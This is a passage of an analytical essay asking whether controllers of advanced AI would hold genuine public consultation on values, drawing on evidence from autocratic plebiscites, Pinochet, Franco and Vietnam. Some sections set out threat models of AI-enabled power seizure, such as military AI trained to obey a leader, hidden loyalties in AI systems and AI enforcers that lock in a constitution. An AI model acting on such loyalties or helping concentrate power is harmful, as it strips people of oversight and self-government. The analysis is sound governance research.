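# Would secure rulers of advanced AI consult the public about values, and would the consultation be genuine?

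## Why might a secure ruler's wish for legitimacy matter to the long reflection?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking steps it cannot reverse, such as settling other star systems. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord put the idea forward. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made it the second stage of a strategy for humanity. Humanity would first reach "existential security", when the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is very low. It would then reflect before acting on a cosmic scale.

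The case for waiting starts from past moral mistakes. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements, including one in which MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, a brilliant and morally serious man who thought slavery justified. MacAskill argued that people today are probably making mistakes as bad, and that a civilisation that expanded before reflecting would carry its mistakes with it. He considered 10,000 years of debate among ten billion people a negligible loss compared with a future of billions of years. In another interview in 2018 he suggested a million years. He wanted AI systems to supply arguments during this time while people kept making the moral judgments, or handed them over only very gradually. He thought it reckless to tell obedient machines to find out what is right and then do it.

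Estimates of the timescale have since fallen a long way. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) argues that once AI can do intellectual work, AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. Stefan Torges of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has the impression that thinkers in the field now take weeks or months seriously. He thinks AI can speed up "learning", which means forming more accurate beliefs, but does much less for "becoming", which means changing what one values. A man might learn from an AI system that a wiser version of himself would give up his wish for revenge, and still want revenge. On Torges's view, people could finish in months only by handing nearly all of the reflection to AI, and with it their authorship of the future. He allows one exception, which is that learning would be enough if there are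 moral truths and grasping them is overwhelmingly motivating.

His distinction applies to rulers too. A ruler can learn from a survey, or from a well-informed AI system, what his subjects value without changing his own aims.

### Who would call the meeting?

Much of the writing on the long reflection describes "humanity" as doing the reflecting, without addressing who would convene it. Someone would have to restrain the people and companies that preferred to act at once, and anyone strong enough to do that could also skip the reflection.

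Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* offers a fairly concrete answer. "Viatopia" is MacAskill's newer term for a society on track to a near-best future, and *Why viatopia is important* quotes him as wanting very low existential risk, many flourishing moral views, open options and thoughtful decisions. In the post's example, the country that leads in AI invites representatives of every other country to a constitutional convention. The representatives have one month to write a constitution for the world after human-level AI, covering questions such as who gets the resources of space and what rights AI systems have. If a month is too short, they can adopt a temporary constitution for a year and renegotiate. The hope is that people who reflect a little will see that they should reflect more.

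The same post also describes an opposite ratchet, in which leaders who can hold power for ten years use that time to secure twenty more, and then forty, until nobody can dislodge them or their values. Which process starts depends heavily on what the leading party wants at the outset, and the post gives that party no particular motive for calling a convention. Lukas Gloor, one of the writers in MichaelA's collection, had already doubted in 2018 that long and careful reflection was the most likely outcome.

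### How a few people might control advanced AI

A *controller* is a person or small group whose instructions the most capable AI systems follow. The main reason to expect controllers is that AI could replace the large workforces that big projects have always needed. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. The leaders of such projects have to persuade many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar argues that an AI workforce would remove that need.

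She describes several ways to gain supreme power, which could reinforce one another. The most direct is to seize it. Officials might train military AI to obey a head of state instead of the law, a company might build hidden loyalties into systems it sells to the government, or an attacker with much better hacking tools might take over an army's machines. A developer could also gain power more slowly through wealth, if its AI speeds up its own improvement and puts the developer so far ahead that its economy outgrows the rest of the world's. Ordinary people may be unable to see what is happening or to organise against it, especially if the same few people run the systems that provide their news and advice.

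It could also happen without a plot. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that he expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI advisers, and that a few companies currently decide how those advisers use their discretion.

A few companies already dominate AI hardware. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A large market share is still far from command of a state, and Hadshar treats extreme concentration of power as an uncertain outcome. Laggards might catch up with the leader, competition might keep good models available to everyone, and AI might even make direct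 democracy easier. The question is therefore conditional: if a few people end up in control, would they ask anyone else what the AI should be for?

On the face of it, secure rulers have no reason to consult the public about values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill sketches how a dominant power could make its preferred constitution permanent. It could train an AI system to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, put that system in charge of military and police machines, and store copies in many places. It could then periodically reload the original to check that its successors have not drifted. Keeping power helps a ruler achieve whatever aims he has. If he has these tools and is content with his values, he gains nothing obvious by reconsidering them, and he risks ending up with aims he now dislikes.

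MacAskill adds that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to opponents. A dictator, he says, would not have to do this and could avoid opposing views entirely. He allows that a dictator might reflect at length or later give up power, but he thinks extensive reflection is less likely under dictatorship. He also expects people who win a struggle for total power to be worse than average, with more narcissism and sadism. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) raises the possibility that powerful people would want advice only on carrying out the values they already hold.

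### The argument from legitimacy

This argument is more interesting than hoping for a kind controller because it would work even for a fairly selfish one. It starts from the observation that unelected rulers often make an effort to ask their subjects what they think.

A ruler can ask the public for its views in quite different ways. In a *consultation*, the ruler asks for views but keeps the decision, as in a public comment period on a draft law. A *plebiscite* is a popular vote whose timing and question the ruler chooses, and it can produce a result without anyone having given a reason. *Deliberation* is an exchange of reasons in which both the participants and those who decide may change their minds. It does not require democracy. The political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren, writing about China, use "authoritarian deliberation" to mean persuasion that influences decisions where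 power remains concentrated. The long reflection would be *value deliberation*, which concerns which ends to pursue rather than the best means to ends that nobody is questioning.

*Legitimacy* is an audience's belief that a ruler has the right to rule and that people should obey him. The audience might be the whole population, foreign governments, or only the ruler's own circle.

1. Unelected rulers often consult their subjects, although no election forces them to.
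2. They do it largely because consultation brings them legitimacy or information.
3. Controllers of advanced AI would also want legitimacy or information, and consultation would still be a good way to get it.
4. A consultation held for those reasons would extend to questions of value.
5. Its outcome could change the values that the controllers direct their AI to serve.

Therefore even secure and self-interested controllers would have a reason to hold something like a long reflection.

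The first two premises are claims about history and politics, and there is a good deal of evidence on them. The third takes a pattern found among rulers who had plenty to fear and applies it to people who may have very little to fear. The fourth and fifth could be false even if the premises before them are true. A ruler might get all the legitimacy he wants from a ceremony whose outcome he settled in advance, and all the information he wants from complaints about rents and hospitals, without either affecting the purposes of his rule.

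The wish for legitimacy matters in a limited way, as a possible reason for a ruler to begin the long reflection when nobody can force them to. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests why even a poor reason might be useful. If a short reflection tends to lengthen itself, one begun for a poor reason could still lead to a good outcome. But that depends on the participants having some say over what happens next, and a ruler who wants only approval has good reason to deny them that.

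### Four kinds of security

A *secure ruler* is one whom subjects and rivals cannot realistically remove. This definition covers very different situations, and the third premise may hold in only some of them.

A ruler may be secure from elections, because there are none or because they cannot unseat him. He may be secure from revolt, because the population could not overthrow him even if most people wanted to. He may be secure from rivals inside the regime, such as generals, ministers or fellow members of a ruling committee. He may also not depend on human workers. This last kind of security is easy to overlook, because a ruler who does depend on them can lose his power without anyone removing him, if farmers stop delivering grain, clerks lose the files and soldiers fail to turn up.

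Rulers in the historical evidence usually had only the first kind of security. No vote could remove an emperor or a party secretary, but an uprising or a coup sometimes could, and these rulers relied on huge numbers of people to collect taxes and carry out orders. If they consulted the public, they may have done so because of one of these vulnerabilities. Consultation by rulers who faced no election therefore does not show that they would have consulted if they had nothing to fear.

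A controller of advanced AI might have all four. Elections could continue. In another 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a future in which voters choose whichever candidate offers the best material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, investment and what people get to hear. Revolt becomes hopeless if loyal machines do the policing, and MacAskill expects leaders to gain the ability to prevent internal rebellion unless someone deliberately limits it. He also supposes that a later regime might design its population to approve of it, and so would not need to watch them. He imagines a Stalin who protects himself against insiders by filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Hadshar notes that governments now have a selfish interest in healthy and contented citizens, who work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Governments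 would lose that interest if most of their revenue came from AI companies instead of people's labour.

Having all four kinds of security is an extreme case. In a group of five controllers, each member has at least four possible rivals, and none of these kinds of security would remove the threat from foreign powers with their own advanced AI. Security would probably also arrive one part at a time. Someone who already commands the best AI systems may still need engineers, chip factories and a cooperative army for some years. During that time he would resemble past rulers more than he would later, and a motive that disappears under complete security could still influence him.

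### A test of genuineness

Rulers who consult the public nearly always call the consultation sincere, so their saying so is poor evidence that it is. Four conditions give a better test, and they apply equally well to a village meeting and a world convention.

1. *Value questions are on the agenda.* Asking people how to shorten hospital queues does not meet this condition. Asking whether humanity should create vast numbers of digital minds, or settle the galaxy at all, does.
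2. *Dissent is safe.* Participants can reject the ruler's own values without risking their liberty, their income or their access to AI. Where they cannot, many will report views they do not hold, and the ruler will learn little from the answers.
3. *The organiser has not fixed the result beforehand.* Rulers can fix a result by miscounting votes, but also by picking the participants, wording the question, or working on public opinion until only one answer seems thinkable.
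4. *The result can change what the AI is directed to do.* For rulers without AI, the equivalent is a change in the aims of the state. The condition does not demand that the result bind the ruler. It does demand that he could lose the argument and act accordingly, and the most convincing evidence is a case in which a ruler gave up something he had wanted.

Secure controllers could then do one of three things. They might hold *genuine deliberation*, which meets all four conditions. They might stage a *managed ritual*, a consultation whose agenda and result the organiser controls, so that it cannot change the decision. Or they might hold *no consultation*. These categories cover only consultation about values. A controller who listened carefully to complaints about housing and acted on them, but never asked anyone what the AI should ultimately pursue, would belong in the third.

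## What does a ruler gain from consulting people who cannot vote him out?

A premise of the argument from legitimacy is that unelected rulers consult the public mainly to gain information or legitimacy. A ruler wants information to make better decisions, and legitimacy so that people will accept whatever he decides. A consultation might serve one purpose well and the other badly.

A ruler may hope to convince his subjects, the staff who carry out his orders, foreign governments or himself, and a ceremony that convinces one of these audiences may not convince another. The model in *Authoritarian Elections* also covers rulers who hold elections to share power with other members of the elite, draw in possible opponents or arrange a peaceful exit. But these aims mostly involve bargaining over offices and money, which gives a ruler little reason to ask ordinary people what they value.

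### Approval from subjects

A ruler who relies on force alone has to watch and punish people, which is expensive and can provoke the protests he was trying to prevent. People who think they ought to obey need less watching. Gerschewski's *Legitimacy in Autocracies* distinguishes this belief in the ruler's legitimacy from mere support. A man who detests the government but marches in its parades to help his career supports it, because his behaviour helps it survive, but he does not regard it as legitimate.

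Gerschewski adapts the theorist David Beetham's three conditions for legitimacy to autocracies. The ruler follows rules that people have come to expect. He justifies those rules by appealing to something his subjects accept, such as a religion or the memory of an anti-colonial struggle. And his subjects visibly confer legitimacy on him, for example by voting, swearing an oath or joining a rally. Consultation could serve as this visible act. Someone who has commented on a draft law has taken part in making it, and may feel bound by it even if the ruler ignored the comment. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments.

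Some rulers could not use consultation this way. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) distinguished authority that rests on law, on tradition and on charisma, meaning the exceptional powers followers see in a leader. A king who rules because his ancestors did does not need to ask anyone. A charismatic leader regards recognition as his followers' duty, and Weber remarked that no prophet had ever thought his gift depended on the masses' opinion of him. Asking for that opinion might even weaken the leader's claim to authority.

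Most autocrats today claim to rule at the people's request as well as for their benefit, and they hold and win elections to support this claim, as Adam Przeworski observes in *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022). Many have also held plebiscites, sometimes more to intimidate than to persuade. In *Explaining the Paradox of Plebiscites* (2018), Qvortrup, O'Leary and Wintrobe studied 162 referendums held in autocratic and unfree states between 1800 and 2012.

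### Przeworski's objection

Rulers may want the public's approval even when they don't need it. Przeworski, who lived in Communist Poland, recalls that most people there opposed the regime, but nobody believed it could fall, because the Soviet army would not allow it. People put up with the government because they saw no alternative, and their low opinion of it made little difference. The number of opponents began to matter only when it became clear that the Soviets could not or would not intervene.

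*Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, an earlier working paper of his, has a simple model of why private opinion might have so little effect. A member of the ruling group is deciding whether to back a move towards reform, which will succeed if *k* people back it. If he joins and at least *k* − 1 others do too, he is on the winning side and can expect a reward. If fewer do, he will probably suffer for joining. If he stays out, he is in danger only if the move succeeds. His choice therefore depends heavily on how many others he expects to join, and he may dislike the regime just as much in the years when he does nothing as in the year when he defects. On this account, a loss of legitimacy matters when it becomes public, through mass unrest or refusal to comply, because people then learn that others may be about to act.

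A ruler who doubles his private approval may gain little as long as no organised alternative exists. Consultation may also be risky, because it lets discontented people find one another. This risk worried Poland's leaders. In 1965 they let voters reject the proposed candidates for the smallest rural councils at pre-election meetings and nominate others from the floor. A study Przeworski helped write found that the new candidates had almost the same party membership as the ones they replaced, and found no sign of a movement against the ruling party. The leadership still could not tolerate the uncertainty, and critics denounced the study as Trotskyite and revisionist.

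Approval still has some value despite this objection. The Polish case suggests it would have been useful once the Soviet guarantee lapsed, because a popular government would have had fewer opponents to worry about. Approval looks to me more like insurance than the foundation of a regime, and its value depends on how likely an alternative is to appear.

Consultation competes with other ways of winning public support, such as raising living standards. Przeworski complains that many models of autocracy ignore performance. He points out that poor peasants in Chongqing who now live in well-kept city flats, on incomes that have doubled every five years, do not need anyone to tell them they are better off.

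### Foreign governments and the ruler's staff

Foreign governments are in some ways an easier audience. They can recognise a ruler, trade with him and lend him money without admiring him, and a referendum or a published round of comments gives them something to tell critics at home. Even on Przeworski's sceptical view, the ruler could benefit considerably. His *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* lists strong foreign pressure for reform among the signals that can split a ruling group, because each member starts to expect the others to move. A ruler who keeps foreign critics quiet removes one of those signals. He only has to look acceptable from abroad to do this, but he gains nothing if no foreign power cares how he governs.

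A ruler generally has more to fear from his staff than from mass protest, which, by the counts Przeworski cites, causes only about one in eight breakdowns of authoritarian regimes. Weber thought habit, pay and personal affection were not enough to hold an administrative staff together. A soldier who obeys for money, for example, may switch sides if someone else offers more. Staff also have to believe that the ruler is entitled to give them orders, and Weber observed that every system of authority tries to cultivate this belief.

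Weber also described rulers so secure that they can stop claiming legitimacy to their subjects. This happens when the subjects are helpless and the ruler and his guards have an obvious shared interest against them. Even then, he argued, the staff's reasons for accepting the ruler's authority greatly affect how the regime works.

A ruler might consult the public largely to win the cooperation of his own officials. A policeman who has to clear a square, or a clerk who has to evict a family, may do it more willingly if he thinks the people approved the policy. But officials also run the consultation, and those who choose the participants or count the replies know how far to trust the result. A ruler could also consult his officials instead of the public.

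In *King John's Christmas cards*, the political scientist Rodney Barker (2001) uses the medieval mass to show that a ceremony can be aimed at insiders. The priest withdrew behind a screen, which reminded the peasants of their place. He didn't need to perform a ritual there to have that effect, but he performed an elaborate one in front of other clergy because they needed convincing too.

### The ruler as his own audience

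Barker goes further and argues that rulers are the main audience for their own claims to legitimacy. He finds *self-legitimation*, rulers' efforts to justify their rule to themselves and their inner circle, in many kinds of regime. Henry III of England spent the equivalent of two years' royal income on Westminster Abbey, although only a tiny part of the population was likely to see it. The carvings of Trajan's victories on his column in Rome are so hard to make out that archaeologists use binoculars. Ordinary Iraqis entered Saddam Hussein's palaces only when the regime brought them in to deter air raids.

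Barker turns to Weber for an explanation. Weber wrote that a fortunate man is seldom content with being fortunate. He also wants to know that he has a right to his good fortune, and that people who have less deserve less. In Weber's words, "Good fortune thus wants to be 'legitimate' fortune." Barker also cites Inis Claude, a scholar of international organisation, who thought that powerful people have consciences like everyone else and cannot comfortably think of themselves as tyrants.

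Barker acknowledges that he infers this need from how regularly rulers behave this way, and he does not claim that it predicts what they will do. Some of his examples have other explanations, since a palace is also pleasant to live in and may impress a ruler's generals. Still, vanity and conscience are common enough that rulers probably have at least one of them.

It is less clear that self-legitimation leads to consultation. In most of Barker's examples, the ruler legitimates himself without involving his subjects. Barker notes that objects are always available for confirming a ruler's authority, and are more malleable and reliable than people. A throne, for example, cannot disagree with the ruler. Consultation would reassure a ruler who sees himself as the servant of his people, but one who believes that God chose him, or that he is much cleverer than everyone else, would probably look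 for reassurance elsewhere.

This motive might favour an honest consultation in one respect. A ruler who fixed the result would know it, and so ought to take little comfort from it. I would not put much weight on this.

 

Rulers are as capable of self-deception as anyone, and subordinates who want to please can fix the result without telling him.

### Information and the dictator's dilemma

People are less likely to tell a ruler what they think if they fear him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Repression silences opponents, but it also makes loyal subjects and secret enemies sound alike, so the ruler cannot tell how much support he has. He may prepare for a revolt that nobody is planning, or trust the applause and be unprepared for a real one. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist ruler of Romania, called a mass rally in Bucharest in December 1989. Part of the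 crowd turned on him, and a firing squad shot him four days later.

The same fear affects the answers people give when a ruler consults them. Timur Kuran, another economist, uses the term *preference falsification* for stating a view one does not hold because the true one is risky to voice. Przeworski concludes that nobody can predict what people will do from what they profess. He illustrates the problem with a Polish joke about a party meeting where everyone except Comrade Kowalski has commented on the secretary's speech about the dangers of American imperialism. When the secretary asks whether he has no opinion, Kowalski replies that he has one but is not sure he agrees with it.

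Fear can also outlast the threat. Przeworski describes it becoming a habit, until people no longer notice that they are holding anything back. When he and a friend were guests of an economics dean in Havana, the friend asked her whether she believed what Marx wrote in *Capital*. The question baffled her, and she said that she taught it because it was in the programme. A promise of anonymity might not have drawn out a hidden opinion, because she may not have had one. This is a bigger obstacle for questions of value than for practical ones. A villager who has long kept quiet about a dry well still knows that it is dry, but he may never have worked out what he thinks the state is for.

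A ruler also has most to gain from candour on practical questions, because the officials he depends on have their own reasons to mislead him. A county official who has stolen the money for a bridge will report that the bridge is finished, but a consultation lets the ruler hear directly from the people who still have to wade across the river. He can make it safe for them to denounce the mayor without making it safe to denounce him. Consultation also gives him somebody to blame. Przeworski thinks that Stalin and Mao turned popular anger against bureaucrats to protect themselves, and that many workers and peasants supported the purges.

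China offers some evidence that rulers get usable information this way. The state spends money collecting public comments on policy, and hundreds of thousands of people send them in, even though the comments do not bind anyone and officials can keep the critical ones private. To test whether this consultation improved policy, the political scientist Dimitar Gueorguiev built a database of measures adopted by governments below the national level. In *Retrofitting Communism* (2014), he reports that these governments had repealed none of the policies on which they had consulted the public, and had amended them significantly less often than other policies. We would expect this if the comments had exposed mistakes early, but the evidence is indirect, because officials may also hesitate to withdraw a policy after consulting on it publicly. Local governments may also have their own reasons to consult.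 In the township of Zeguo, people who took part in budget meetings approved more of the local government than non-participants did, but thought no better of the national leaders.

### What candour is worth

Suppose a ruler must choose between policy A and policy B. He gains 100 if he chooses the right one and nothing otherwise. He thinks there is a 0.6 probability that A is right, so without advice he picks A, for an expected gain of 60.

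Now he consults the public, whose answer is correct 80% of the time whichever policy is right. If he follows their advice, he can expect to gain 80, which is 20 more than he could expect from choosing A without consulting them.

If his subjects are so frightened that they always answer "A", he learns nothing. He chooses A, as he would have without consulting them, and can expect 60. Fear may instead distort only some of the answers. The third row of the table assumes it turns half of the "B" answers into "A".

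| How subjects answer | Ruler's expected gain | Chance that A is right after an "A" | Chance that B is right after a "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 80 | 86% | 73% |
| Fear turns half of the "B" answers into "A" | 70 | 69% | 73% |
| Always "A" | 60 | 60% | No "B" answers |

When some people are too afraid to criticize the ruler, he loses half of what he gained by asking. Praise (an "A") becomes much weaker evidence because some people give it only out of fear, while criticism (a "B") is rarer but as reliable as before. A ruler who punishes the few remaining critics therefore loses his best information.

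The ruler also has to think that he might be wrong. If he were already more than 80% sure of A, an honest "B" would not change his mind, and the consultation would be worth nothing to him. Przeworski describes authoritarian bureaucrats like this in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*. They assume that one set of policies is best and that they know which it is, so leaving the choice open seems irrational to them. When a policy fails, they conclude that they need a new correct policy, and perhaps more repression until things improve.

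### Appearance, candour and ends

A consultation can give a ruler legitimacy as long as it looks convincing to the audience he cares about. But to learn what people think, he needs them to answer honestly, unless he can find out another way, such as by spying on them. These two aims can conflict. Higashijima's *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* describes this conflict in elections. A dictator who manipulates an election loses some of what he could have gained from it, but if he makes it too transparent, he may not win by much. Higashijima argues that dictators who can win support by handing out economic benefits are less likely to cheat, because they can expect to win by a large margin anyway. An unpopular ruler has a harder choice, though he could hold a rigged plebiscite for show and collect complaints in private.

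Neither motive gives the ruler much reason to ask the public what his aims should be. If he wants to appear devoted to the nation's values, he might stage a discussion of them, but he could write the conclusion in advance, and a vote on pensions might impress people just as much. If he wants information, the "right" policy in the example was the one that best served his existing aims, so he would have good reason to listen to honest subjects who told him that B would serve those aims better than A. Hearing that the aims themselves were bad would not help him choose between A and B, and he would gain nothing from it unless he already doubted them.

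## Do secure rulers consult, or mainly insecure ones?

The argument from legitimacy starts from the claim that unelected rulers often consult their subjects. Data on plebiscites support this claim. *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* (2023), by the political scientists Alberto Penadés and Sergio Velasco, builds on their earlier study of 578 dictators who ruled between 1946 and 2008, 27% of whom held a plebiscite. The share was over 41% for whole regimes, which can span several leaders, as Egypt's did with Nasser and Sadat.

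It is unclear whether rulers consult mainly when they fear a coup or an uprising. Plebiscites seem to roughly fit that pattern. Public comment and complaint systems are harder to explain this way, because some very stable regimes run them on an enormous scale.

### Which dictators hold plebiscites

Penadés and Velasco see plebiscites as something rulers use against rivals and opponents. So they expected military rulers, who have to worry about other officers, to hold the most, and monarchs, the most settled rulers, to hold the fewest. Military dictators were indeed more likely than civilian ones to call a plebiscite, as were dictators in semi-competitive regimes, which tolerate some opposition. Plebiscites also tended to come early in a regime's life, when its leaders had had little time to establish themselves.

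Estimates in Penadés and Velasco's later study imply that, controlling for wealth and the number of elections, military regimes were roughly sixteen times as likely as monarchies to end at any given time. Regimes built around one person were about ten times as likely as monarchies to end, and party regimes about five times. The rulers most inclined to hold plebiscites were therefore among the least secure.

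Generals who have just seized power may consult because they lack an accepted claim to rule, not because they are afraid. A king inherits such a claim and, as Weber pointed out, does not need to ask. Insecurity and a weak claim usually go together, so comparing generals with kings cannot show which one leads rulers to consult. This matters for AI because a controller might have as weak a claim as any junta and still be more secure than any king.

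Recent events in Africa fit the pattern for military rulers. *The World of Referendums* (Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2026) lists ten countries in and around the Sahel that have had military coups since 2020. Military regimes in four of them have since put a constitution to a vote: Mali and Chad in 2023, Gabon in 2024 and Guinea in 2025. Guinea's coup leader, General Mamady Doumbouya, had promised in 2021 not to run for president, but the new constitution allowed military leaders to stay in power. By the official count, 89% of voters approved it, although opposition groups boycotted the vote and the regime severely restricted the media. Doumbouya won the presidency later that year. A plebiscite can also fail to protect a ruler. Alpha Condé, the president Doumbouya overthrew, had won approval for a new constitution that let him seek a third term not long before the coup.

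Gut argues in *Referendums in Non-Democracies* that a referendum is generally a sign that someone is challenging an autocrat's rule. The study tests several kinds of challenge as triggers for referendums in authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2020. A challenged autocrat could call an election instead, but Gut told Swissinfo that even a sham election needs candidates, a party structure and a harmless opposition, and that involving so many people creates risks. A referendum needs only a question, which the ruler can word as he likes and ask when it suits him.

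Among the 162 referendums that Qvortrup and colleagues studied, yes votes of at least 99% tended to come from ethnically divided autocracies and from "sultanistic" regimes, in which one man runs the state more or less as his private property. Communist states could have arranged such results but seldom did, because they already had an apparatus for watching people and making them display their loyalty. A ruler without such an apparatus could use the vote itself to make people acknowledge his authority.

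Another possible explanation is that communist states already held regular single-candidate elections with near-unanimous results, so a plebiscite with 99% approval might have added nothing. On either explanation, rulers with the most thorough control had less use for plebiscites.

The two studies' findings on ethnic division appear to conflict because the studies address different questions. Penadés and Velasco, who found plebiscites more common in homogeneous societies, were explaining why a dictator holds any plebiscite at all, while Qvortrup and colleagues were explaining why some results are close to unanimous.

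### Why an unbelievable result still helps

A ruler can benefit from announcing that 97% of voters support him even though he can't expect everyone to believe it. This is because, as in Przeworski's model, whether people oppose him depends on how many others they expect to join them.

Suppose a shopkeeper who dislikes the ruler is deciding whether to join a protest. If he joins and it succeeds, he gains 10. If he joins and it fails, the police arrest him and he loses 30. If he stays at home, he neither gains nor loses. He should join only if he thinks the protest has more than a 75% chance of success, because at 75% the expected gain (0.75 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 30).

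Suppose the shopkeeper puts the chance at 80%, and then the ruler announces his 97%. The shopkeeper knows the figure exaggerates the ruler's popularity, because he voted yes himself out of fear. But he can't tell which of his neighbours did the same, and he has just learned that nearly all of them will do as they are told. If his estimate falls to 70%, he stays at home. Other opponents make the same calculation, and each one who stays at home lowers the chance of success for the rest, even though nobody likes the ruler any better than before.

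The opponents could solve their problem by talking to each other, but the vote makes talking more dangerous. Any acquaintance might be a real supporter, or might report a critic to look like a supporter. Penadés and Velasco cite research on social conformity in which people who privately reject a norm still punish others for breaking it.

A huge majority can also discourage coups from inside the regime. To produce that majority, whether by fraud or by pressure, a ruler needs governors, policemen and clerks to carry out his orders in every district. A general considering a coup can see that they obeyed. He can also expect little unrest, which makes it harder to present himself as the man restoring order.

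A plebiscite of this kind does not ease the dictator's dilemma, because it hides people's real views from the ruler as well as from his opponents.

### Do plebiscites keep rulers in power?

Penadés and Velasco tested whether holding plebiscites helps authoritarian regimes survive, using data on 268 regimes between 1946 and 2008. In one model, holding at least one plebiscite was associated with a risk of collapse about 27% lower, though the standard error is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 6% to about 45%. In another model, which fitted the data better, it was associated with a regime lasting over 46% longer.

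A bigger problem is that these models record only whether a regime ever held a plebiscite, and long-lived regimes had more time to hold one. Suppose plebiscites had no effect and every regime had a 10% chance of holding one in any year. A regime that lasted two years would have a 19% chance of holding at least one, compared with 88% for a regime that lasted twenty years. Regimes with plebiscites would then seem to last longer. Real plebiscites tend to come early, which reduces this bias, but a regime that falls in its first year still has hardly any time to hold one. Rulers who can organise a successful plebiscite may also already have firm control of the state.

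The evidence on coups is more convincing because it tracks regimes year by year. The risk of a coup fell in the first few years after a plebiscite, stayed low for about ten years and then returned to normal. The risk of mass protest followed a similar pattern, but the effect was clearly significant only in the model that controlled for both kinds of election. That model had 495 observations, compared with 1,261 in the simplest one. Its estimated risk of protest was lowest about five years after the vote and returned to its initial level after about eleven.

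Ordinary authoritarian elections seem to work differently from plebiscites. Penadés and Velasco cite research by Knutsen and colleagues, who found that holding an election makes a regime more likely to fall in the short run, even though regimes that hold elections last longer overall. An election gives opponents a chance to organise, while a plebiscite mostly discourages them for a while, until they can regroup.

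If this is right, a plebiscite benefits a ruler by reducing the risk of coups and, less certainly, of protests. A ruler who faced neither risk would not benefit in this way. He might still want a plebiscite to impress foreigners or reassure himself, but these studies don't estimate how often rulers hold them for such reasons.

### Franco and Pinochet

Francisco Franco held a referendum in 1947, even though he appeared secure. He had won the Spanish Civil War in 1939, and no force inside Spain had a realistic chance of defeating his army. The referendum was on a law of succession that declared Spain a kingdom, made Franco head of state for life and let him choose the next king. Officially, about 93% of those who voted said yes.

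Franco had less to fear from revolt than from his own side. Some of his generals were royalists, and the heir to the throne had publicly called on him to step aside in 1945. A vote on whether Franco should rule for ever might have united his rivals against him. Penadés and Velasco point out that he instead offered the royalists a monarchy, which they probably found easier to accept because opposing Franco would then have meant opposing a monarchy too. He also had foreign opinion to consider, since the United Nations had recommended in December 1946 that its members withdraw their ambassadors from Madrid.

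Augusto Pinochet had more obvious rivals. He took power in Chile in 1973 as one of four service chiefs who formed a junta, and by the end of 1977 he clearly led it but did not yet fully control it. After the United Nations condemned his government's human rights record, he called a "national consultation" for January 1978, in which he asked Chileans to support him against foreign aggression. The vote involved no question of policy or constitutional law. Officially, about three-quarters of voters backed him.

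The historian Robert Barros, whom Penadés and Velasco cite, argues that Pinochet held the consultation partly to establish his superiority over the rest of the junta. Gustavo Leigh, the head of the air force, had objected to the vote, and Pinochet removed him that July. Chile's underground opposition understood how the vote would affect ordinary people. Its leaflets urged them not to be afraid to say what they thought, and not to say yes when they meant no.

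Both men could have stayed in office without consulting the public, at least for a time. In both cases, the audience that mattered most was probably a small number of officers. The men may also have wanted the public to like them, but both cases can be explained without that.

### Two votes that the generals lost

Dictators almost never lose plebiscites. The best-known exceptions, Uruguay in 1980 and Chile in 1988, are also the clearest cases of a consultation changing what the rulers did.

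Chile's 1980 constitution provided for a vote on whether the junta's chosen candidate should govern for another eight years. The junta chose Pinochet, and in October 1988 about 56% of voters rejected him. He could have avoided the vote by holding parliamentary elections or stepping aside for another leader, according to the political scientist Mark Walker, whose work Penadés and Velasco discuss. But Pinochet expected to win, and Orlando Sáenz, whom Walker quotes, thought he "lived in a world of make-believe".

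He obeyed the result, though not entirely by choice. On the night of the vote he asked the other members of the junta for emergency powers, and they refused. Fernando Matthei, who had replaced Leigh as head of the air force, told reporters that the No side had won before the government admitted it. An elected civilian took over as president in 1990.

Uruguay's armed forces wrote a constitution that would have given officers a permanent role in government, and put it to a vote in November 1980. About 57% of voters rejected it. The generals accepted the result, and civilians returned to power in 1985 after several years of negotiation.

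These votes do much better than Franco's on one of the four conditions of genuineness, because the rulers gave up something they wanted. But both votes depended on the rulers misjudging public opinion, and both took place under collective military rule, where no one man could easily cancel the result. In 1988 Pinochet had colleagues with their own troops who would not help him ignore the vote. A secure controller could misjudge the public just as badly, but by definition he would have no such colleagues. Rulers who deliberately bind themselves are a separate case.

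### Public comment in Vietnam

Plebiscites may give too gloomy a picture of consultation, because they are occasional and dramatic. Settled regimes often ask the public to comment on laws instead. The Communist Party of Vietnam has governed the whole country for about half a century without legal opposition, and in 2025 it ran one of the largest consultations ever recorded.

From 6 May to 5 June 2025, Vietnam's government asked for comments on amendments to the 2013 constitution. *More than 280 million public opinions on amendments to 2013 Constitution*, an article in the Communist Party newspaper Nhan Dan, gives the official figures of 280,226,909 comments, a 99.75% approval rate and 288,546 events. Vietnam has only about 100 million people, so the total must count many of them more than once. The justice minister told Vietnam Economic News, in *Renewing legislative thinking to promote democracy*,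 that more than 20 million citizens took part through VNeID, the state's identity app.

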